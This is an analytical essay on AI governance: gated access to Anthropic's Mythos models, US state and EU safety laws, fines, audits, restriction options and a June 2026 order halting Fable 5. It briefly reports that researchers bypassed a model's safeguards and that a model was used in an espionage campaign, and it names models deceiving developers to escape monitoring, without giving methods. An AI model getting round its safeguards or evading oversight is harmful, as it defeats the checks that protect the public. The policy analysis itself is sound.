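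Glasswing shows how many steps have to fit within a cyber buffer. Someone has to find, check and report the flaw, then write and release a patch, and users have to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but people still do most of the other work. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is well within a four-month buffer, so the main problem is the backlog of flaws waiting to be patched.

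Defenses against biological misuse take longer to prepare. A government can buy respirators within months if factories have the capacity, but a new kind of vaccine may need years of trials. A four-month delay would do little to help develop such a vaccine unless the work had started well before the capability appeared.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already available models much better at hacking, or several new dangers might arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

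Her argument weakens the case against claim 4, because controls that expire can't completely replace restriction. But it also weakens claim 5, because if open-weight developers can match a dangerous capability within months, the protection from restricting frontier developers expires too. A restriction is better than access controls only if it lengthens the buffer or stops attackers who would have evaded the controls during that time.

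### Who gets the defensive tools

The first organisations to get Mythos Preview included companies such as Microsoft, which already had large security teams. Starting with them made sense because one repair to Windows protects millions of people. Anthropic could also vet 50 organisations faster than 50,000.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By August it was focusing the expansion on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A small hospital needs help because nobody there works full-time on security, and it may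 struggle to meet such requirements for the same reason.

The October tiers are more open. Universities, non-profits, smaller security firms and individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Applicants need a paid plan. From 15 December, organisations also need phishing-resistant logins, and their software can no longer connect using long-lived passwords. These precautions are sensible, but a school with only one technician, who has other duties, may not find time for them.

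Such a school or hospital may not need direct access. In August, Anthropic began working with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside products that hospitals and utilities already buy. The customer receives a list of suggested patches, for example, but cannot give the model instructions. This arrangement is promising because it gives defenders the results and leaves a malicious customer very little to misuse. But it doesn't help a hospital that cannot afford the product or has nobody to install the patches.

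Volunteer maintainers have a different problem, which is too little time to fix flaws. Anthropic now offers open-source projects regular free scans to find them. Cash can pay a person to write and test a repair, but in the support Anthropic announced in April, credits for using a model were worth up to 25 times as much as the cash. A further $35 million announced in August is also in credits, although some of it will go to groups that patch flaws in widely used projects.

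More scanning could even make things worse for a while. In a joint report, the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP expect attackers with AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. They conclude that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as quoted by CyberScoop.

Access is also unequal between countries. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, received access to Mythos months after the first partners, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The agency has run only small experiments because it does not want to send sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would avoid that problem, but attackers could also do this, and the developer would be unable to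 monitor them.

### Who controls the gate

The Stimson Center's main objection to gated access is that it lets a few companies and US agencies decide who may use powerful AI. It cites Fable 5's hidden switching to an older model as a small example of what a company can do when users cannot see how it handles their requests. Other countries have a further reason to worry, because selected organisations regained Mythos after the June order only with the US government's permission, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026). The Stimson Center expects countries that fear losing access to turn to Chinese models.

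It also argues that money and attention spent on keeping attackers out could have gone into resilience. This is less convincing for Glasswing, which restricted access to make systems more resilient. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have given maintainers the same list of flaws but let attackers look for them too. A better version of the objection is that the programme paid for more work on finding flaws than on fixing them.

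Gated access does not guarantee that the users are defenders. According to The Indian Express, the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. An American official might consider that use legitimate, but a hospital patient in a country the agency targets probably would not, and vetting by Anthropic and the US government does not protect that patient.

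The best reply is that some gatekeeper is unavoidable while a model is dangerous and defenders are still catching up. Giving everyone access is also a decision made for the people exposed to attack, who have no more say in it than in a decision to restrict access. On this view, the gatekeeper should be accountable and should widen access as the danger falls. Anthropic has partly done this by publishing its criteria and opening the lowest tier to individuals.

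But the company can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply to the same company after seven days. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right place for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could hear appeals and make sure that small hospitals got help, but it would need the power to overrule the developer, which a law could provide. If the law also prohibited developers from giving certain capabilities to unvetted users, it would restrict them, though much more narrowly than a ban on the model.

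## Testing safety laws as a check

Developers can rewrite their own access rules at any time. A law can make those rules binding without forbidding any release. If legal duties to test, report and submit to audits protect people well enough, claim 4 is false.

Five questions help to judge any such law:

1. Which developers and models does it cover?
2. What does it make them do?
3. Who checks that they have done it?
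4. What does a breach cost?
5. Can anyone act before harm occurs?

### Four laws compared

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds annual independent audits from 2028. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

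The table follows the legal texts. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train the model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | General-purpose models; the strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations |
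| Requires | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | Same, but report within 72 hours | Same, but report within 72 hours | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Who checks | State officials; no audit | A new state office; no audit | An independent auditor every year | The Commission, which can test the model itself |
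| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, wherever the company is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A company that only hosts or builds on somebody else's model has no duties under the New York law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so a hospital that buys a chatbot doesn't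 have to write a safety framework.

A framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds and protects the model's parameters from theft. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers, but New York's Act does not.

### What the state laws leave out

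All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading human control; or carrying out a cyberattack or another serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

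This definition covers a terrorist who uses a model to build a pathogen. But it probably excludes a criminal who directs a model through an attack on a hospital, because the criminal is supervising the model. The 2025 espionage campaign is harder to classify, since Claude did most of the work and people made the main decisions. The state laws therefore cover biological misuse much better than cyber misuse.

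They also exclude information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, which is a sensible use of marginal risk. However, the other source can't be another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse itself by saying that an open-weight model would have given the same help.

The duty to report incidents often begins too late. If someone steals a model's parameters, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. By then, the thief may have been using the model for months. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators deliberately limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. By contrast, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident before anyone is hurt.

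Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large ones.

New York may be able to fix some of these problems without a new law. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the Act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services rulemaking authority and lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

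New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company that fails to file one pays $1,000 a day. Although the rule looks like a licence, officials cannot refuse permission because a model is dangerous, so it is not a restriction in any useful sense.

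Legislators considered stronger measures than they enacted. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they found that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such ban. California's law left out a "kill switch" and third-party audits that appeared in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

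The most useful provision in the state laws may be the requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. A company that publishes a promise to test every model can now be fined for breaking it. But it can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These laws would allow changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause.

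### When the EU can restrict a model

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to models with "systemic risk". Its preamble gives offensive hacking and easier access to weapons as examples of this risk, whether or not a human directs the model. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These rules impose duties but let the developer decide whether to release the model.

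Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

Article 93 therefore allows a restriction. Anyone who cites the EU Act as a milder alternative to restriction is either referring to its other provisions or has partly accepted the argument's conclusion.

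However, developers do not need approval before releasing a model, so the Commission might use this power only after attackers have had access to the model. A recall also cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### What a fine can deter

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million. The maximum state fine for a first violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes.

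New York's original fines were ten times higher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that before the amendment they could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest" and says the governor had pressed for lower penalties.

Even the EU's fine is tiny compared with the worst harms. A fine of $600 million is 0.06 per cent of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster. But a fine for breaking a rule doesn't have to match the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. It only has to make breaking the rule unprofitable:

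fine × probability of being caught > gain from the breach

The gains below are made up, and the company has a 50 per cent chance of being caught.

| Breach | Gain | Expected state fine | Expected EU fine | Which fine deters it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a report | $100,000 | $500,000 | $300 million | Both |
| Skipping a set of safety tests | $5 million | $500,000 | $300 million | Only the EU's |
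| Releasing a model before its safeguards are ready | $1 billion | $500,000 | $300 million | Neither |

Fines can therefore make companies do paperwork and, if the fines are large enough, testing, but they are less likely to delay a very profitable release. A $600 million fine would also be too small in the earlier example of a $2 billion precaution. Taking the precaution would save the developer an expected $1 billion in damages. Even if the developer were certain to be fined for refusing, its total saving would be $1.6 billion, which is less than the precaution costs.

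Catching more breaches also strengthens deterrence. Doubling the probability of being caught raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine does. This makes whistleblower protection valuable, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company skipped a test.

The fines do not compensate victims. New York and Illinois both bar private lawsuits over breaches of their Acts but leave other legal claims intact. A published risk assessment might still help a victim prove that a developer had foreseen the danger, which would ease Shavell's worry about companies that escape suit.

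### What an audit can find

California and New York rely largely on what developers choose to disclose and what employees or other members of the public report. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's audits as a shift from disclosure to verification, and compares them with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

The Illinois auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls and report any serious violations of the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

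The bill passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate with support from AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars and electricity, which governments made safer without banning them. But PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that TechNet, a group of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement.

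The main weakness is that an audit of compliance can show that a developer followed its framework, but not that the framework is any good. A company could pass by following a framework that requires very little.

A yearly audit can also miss new models for months. An auditor who visited Anthropic in March 2026 would have missed both Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June.

The developer also chooses its auditor, who may want to be hired again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering how to avoid this conflict of interest. At the panel it covers, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. He has an interest in light regulation, but auditors do need a standard. Experts still disagree about how much a model would help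 a novice make a virus, so an auditor can't check this the way an accountant checks whether a company's books balance.

Private oversight bodies might develop such standards faster than a government could. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators and set the results they must achieve. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods and could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

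Private regulators might compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks selling those investments paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark want the government to supervise the private regulators and take away the licences of those that fail. This could work for fraud, because officials could count the cases. It is harder for engineered pandemics, because a careless regulator and a careful one would have the same record until a pandemic happened.

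### The White House accord and the federal government

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

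The accord does badly on the five questions. It covers six companies, none of them a Chinese open-weight developer. A company that breaks its promise pays no fine, and the accord gives nobody the power to stop a release. Its best feature is the promise of an external auditor, which could bring outside checks before Illinois requires them in 2028.

State law may make such promises slightly more binding. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a large developer falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its safeguards, the state could fine it up to $1 million.

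The federal government has also preferred voluntary rules for safety. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring. The administration was willing to use binding export controls that same month, so it does not oppose every restriction.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

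In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, denies that either the president or the FTC has this authority.

The administration can influence state law without winning in court. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

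Congress might still pass a national safety law. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the bill proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. As introduced, it would also have barred states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

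In November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A federal minimum would be better for people exposed to misuse, because a weak federal law could not override a strong state one. But a company might have to follow several sets of rules, which is why the technology industry wants one national standard.

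PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association thinks the federal government should oversee national and international risks, while states keep control over how people use AI in areas that states already oversee. That division makes sense for pandemics, which don't stop at state borders, but it leaves people unprotected if the federal government does nothing.

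The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trahan would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Two of the three speakers at a December panel on state AI laws did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year.

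### Whether to regulate uses, models or companies

Laws can target harmful uses of AI, the models themselves or the companies that build them.

Rules on use do little to stop a criminal, who is already breaking the law. They may even burden honest users, such as hospitals, more than hackers, who won't fill in compliance forms. Rules for people who can block a harmful use are more promising. For example, a law could require DNA suppliers to screen orders, whichever AI model the customer used.

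Narayanan and Kapoor think protection against misuse should come mainly from such outside defences. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an AI model's answer is safe depends on context, which the model often lacks. A phishing email may look exactly like an ordinary business email and be dangerous only because of the link it contains or the person who sends it. A model that refused to write anything a scammer might use would be useless to honest businesses.

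The argument fits cyber misuse well, as the innocent-looking steps of the 2025 espionage campaign showed. It is less convincing for detailed help with making a pathogen more infectious, which could be very dangerous even if most people asking were honest. A developer that hosts a model can also see more context than the model does in a single conversation, including who the user is and what else they have asked. This is a reason to regulate the whole service instead of just the model.

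Rules that target models also need a way to decide which models are dangerous. Most use the amount of computing power used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this measure is becoming a poor guide. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models can also perform better when given more time to think about a question, which adds nothing to the training total.

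Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers often train one model on data that another model produced, and it is unclear whether the computing power used to produce that data should count. It is also unclear whether failed training runs should count. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could fall under the law in Illinois but not in California.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies at the frontier, and they count five to ten of these in the United States. The law might apply to any company that spends at least a certain amount on AI research each year. Regulators could then look at everything the company does, including how it protects its research secrets and prevents employees from sabotaging its safety systems. US law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about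 each one.

This approach could miss a small company that copies a dangerous capability cheaply through distillation. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that it also leaves open how strict the rules should be. They want regulation to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, and they don't exclude rules about particular models.

The state laws already mix the two approaches. They use computing power to decide which models they cover and revenue to decide which companies have the most duties. Their safety frameworks address a company's conduct as well as its models.

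### The best design for people who cannot protect themselves

A hospital patient benefits most from rules aimed at companies, combined with tests of each dangerous model before release. The company, not the patient, controls who can use a hosted model, how closely it is monitored for misuse and how well its parameters are guarded. A patient should not have to be injured before anyone investigates.

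The regulator should choose the auditor and pay for the audit with a levy on developers. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so this would be a small change. The auditor should test whether the safeguards work as well as whether the company followed its plan. Developers should also have to report thefts and serious near misses immediately. Fines should increase with a developer's turnover.

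These duties would not require anyone to secure a hospital's computers or screen DNA orders. Governments would need separate rules and public money for that, especially once open-weight models have the same capabilities. Together, the duties, rules and funding could plausibly protect people from most fraud and cybercrime without a restriction, though no government has yet tried all of them.

The harder case is when an auditor finds that a model would greatly help a novice make a pathogen, but the developer intends to release it anyway. Under a law that only imposes duties, the auditor can publish a warning and the state can fine the company, but neither can stop the release. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models with catastrophic risks. That power would be worth far more than a fine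 to people who could die in a pandemic, but it would restrict developers.

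## Choosing a restriction and counting its cost

A government that can stop dangerous releases can also stop useful ones. Whether a restriction would reduce the danger enough to justify its cost (claim 5) depends on which restriction the government chooses.

### Five restrictions, from mildest to strictest

1. **Delayed release:** the developer must wait for a fixed period before releasing a model.
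2. **Limits on who may be served:** the developer may offer the model, or some of its capabilities, only to certain people.
3. **A licence before release:** the developer needs official approval for each model.
4. **A limit on training:** the developer may not build models above a certain size or level of ability without permission.
5. **A general pause:** every developer stops building more advanced models.

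The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, combines a delay with something close to a licence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The executive order of 2 June describes similar early access, but developers can decline it, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

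Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter limits. Their bill would require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). It would also temporarily halt some development and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

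Other proposals would let developers release models freely but allow the government to intervene. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

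Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause a catastrophe on the scale the state laws cover.

None of these proposals is law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the scope and timing of any new rules are uncertain under a divided government.

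### The proportionality test

Courts in Canada and Germany use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. Adapted to AI, it consists of three questions:

1. Would the restriction reduce the danger?
2. Would something milder reduce it just as much?
3. Is the gain worth what people lose?

**Delayed release** reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time to improve defenses. Thirty days is long enough to test a model's safeguards and repair the worst flaws in a browser, but far too short to clear the backlog of repairs in open-source software. Honest users lose little, because they get the model a month later. A voluntary delay would be less restrictive, but a developer in a close race might refuse it.

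**Limits on whom developers may serve** work best when the dangerous capability can be separated from the rest. A law could forbid developers to give unvetted users advanced help with viruses, while leaving the same model available to everyone for schoolwork or accounting. Anthropic already does something similar, so the law would mainly prevent it and its competitors from dropping the practice. The burden falls on honest people who cannot pass the vetting, such as a technician at a small clinic.

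**A licence** is hard to replace when a test finds that a model would greatly help a novice make a pathogen and the developer wants to release it anyway. Of the three release restrictions, only a licence could block a dangerous open-weight model indefinitely. For most models, though, it would add delay and paperwork without making anyone safer. A licence would be easier to justify if it applied only to models with dangerous test results.

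**A limit on training** prevents little more misuse than a limit on release, because attackers cannot use a model that stays inside the company unless they steal it. A government worried about theft could first require developers to guard the parameters better, which would be a much smaller loss than giving up the model.

**A general pause** would not take existing models away from criminals. If only the United States paused, foreign developers could catch up, which is presumably one reason the Sanders–Casar bill calls for international agreements. A pause would also delay the benefits of new models. As a response to misuse alone, it fails the second question, and probably the third. Its supporters mostly worry about AI escaping human control, which a limit on release might not be enough to prevent.

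### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two frontier models. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) calls this the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The dates below come from her article, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

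| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns officials that his researchers have bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic shuts off both models for all users |
| 23 June | An American customer sues the government |
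| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

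The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts may be partly true, since Amodei reportedly argued in several calls that the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model.

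Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it had some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings. She wrote that they did not involve mass exploitation of the model.

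If Anthropic is right, the order fails the first question of the proportionality test, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The government might reply that it was worried about the whole model, not just the flaws in Amazon's report. An administration official said no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. A narrow bypass could be a warning that someone will find a broader one, and the model was unusually dangerous. But Anthropic reports that nobody had found a broad bypass, despite thousands of hours of testing.

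*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a choice between two theories of control. A government can restrict only models that add to what adversaries can already do, or restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Limiting controls to added risk avoids pointless restrictions, but waiting for proof may mean acting after the capability has spread. Restricting any sensitive capability is easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

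The order probably fails the second question too. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to the older Opus 4.8 while it improved its filters, and left Fable 5 running for everything else. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the bypass, the government had a reason to compel him, but it could have ordered this narrower change.

### What Anthropic changed and what customers lost

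Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order improved the safeguards only slightly.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments. These promises may protect people more than the new filter does, because government testers could find the next problem before release, but the promises cover only one company.

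Customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, relies on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers. In its lawsuit, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That may be exaggerated, since Anthropic's other models were still available, but a small company can fall behind quickly if its competitors use something better.

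The order was meant to improve security, but it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute's access to the models during a security test. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies whose software sent requests to Fable 5 automatically could face interruptions.

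### Speed, evidence and legal basis

The government stopped a model within about a day of Jassy's warning, which it could do only because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. Congress, by contrast, had passed no frontier-model law by December.

Fable 5 had already been public for three days when it was shut down. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. If that is true, officials either missed the problem or changed their minds about how serious it was. The shutdown took hours and the return took 18 days, so a mistaken shutdown would have been much slower to correct than to make. A law could limit that delay by making emergency orders expire after a few days unless a judge extended them.

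The public evidence was thin. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. The last question matters because a company needs a written standard to comply with.

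The lack of a standard also made it harder to rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between this dispute and the order, but Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order.

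The legal basis for the Anthropic order was doubtful. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done this with chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems with the restriction. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few named countries, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also treated the use of a model as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's parameters, and the department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that a rival could copy the model's abilities through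 distillation. But under the rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert could work backwards from it to the original code.

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible, particularly over answers that would help someone build tools for cyberattacks. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it. He wants Congress to create a proper licensing framework. Anthropic says it also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

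Congress could fix most of these faults by writing a standard, requiring evidence and allowing appeals. The order is therefore a strong argument against giving officials a vague power, but a weak one against restriction in general.

### Whether restriction leaves people less protected

Some critics think even a well-written restriction would make people less safe, because defenders would lose useful tools, a few organisations would gain too much power, and attackers would soon have equivalent models anyway.

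Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the June order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security experts feared that developers would try to avoid punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Moussouris predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and the new filter's extra false alarms suggest she was right.

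However, iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories considered such capabilities far from unique, which weakens the letter's case. If other models are just as good, the order did little to stop attackers but also took little away from defenders. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, who noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

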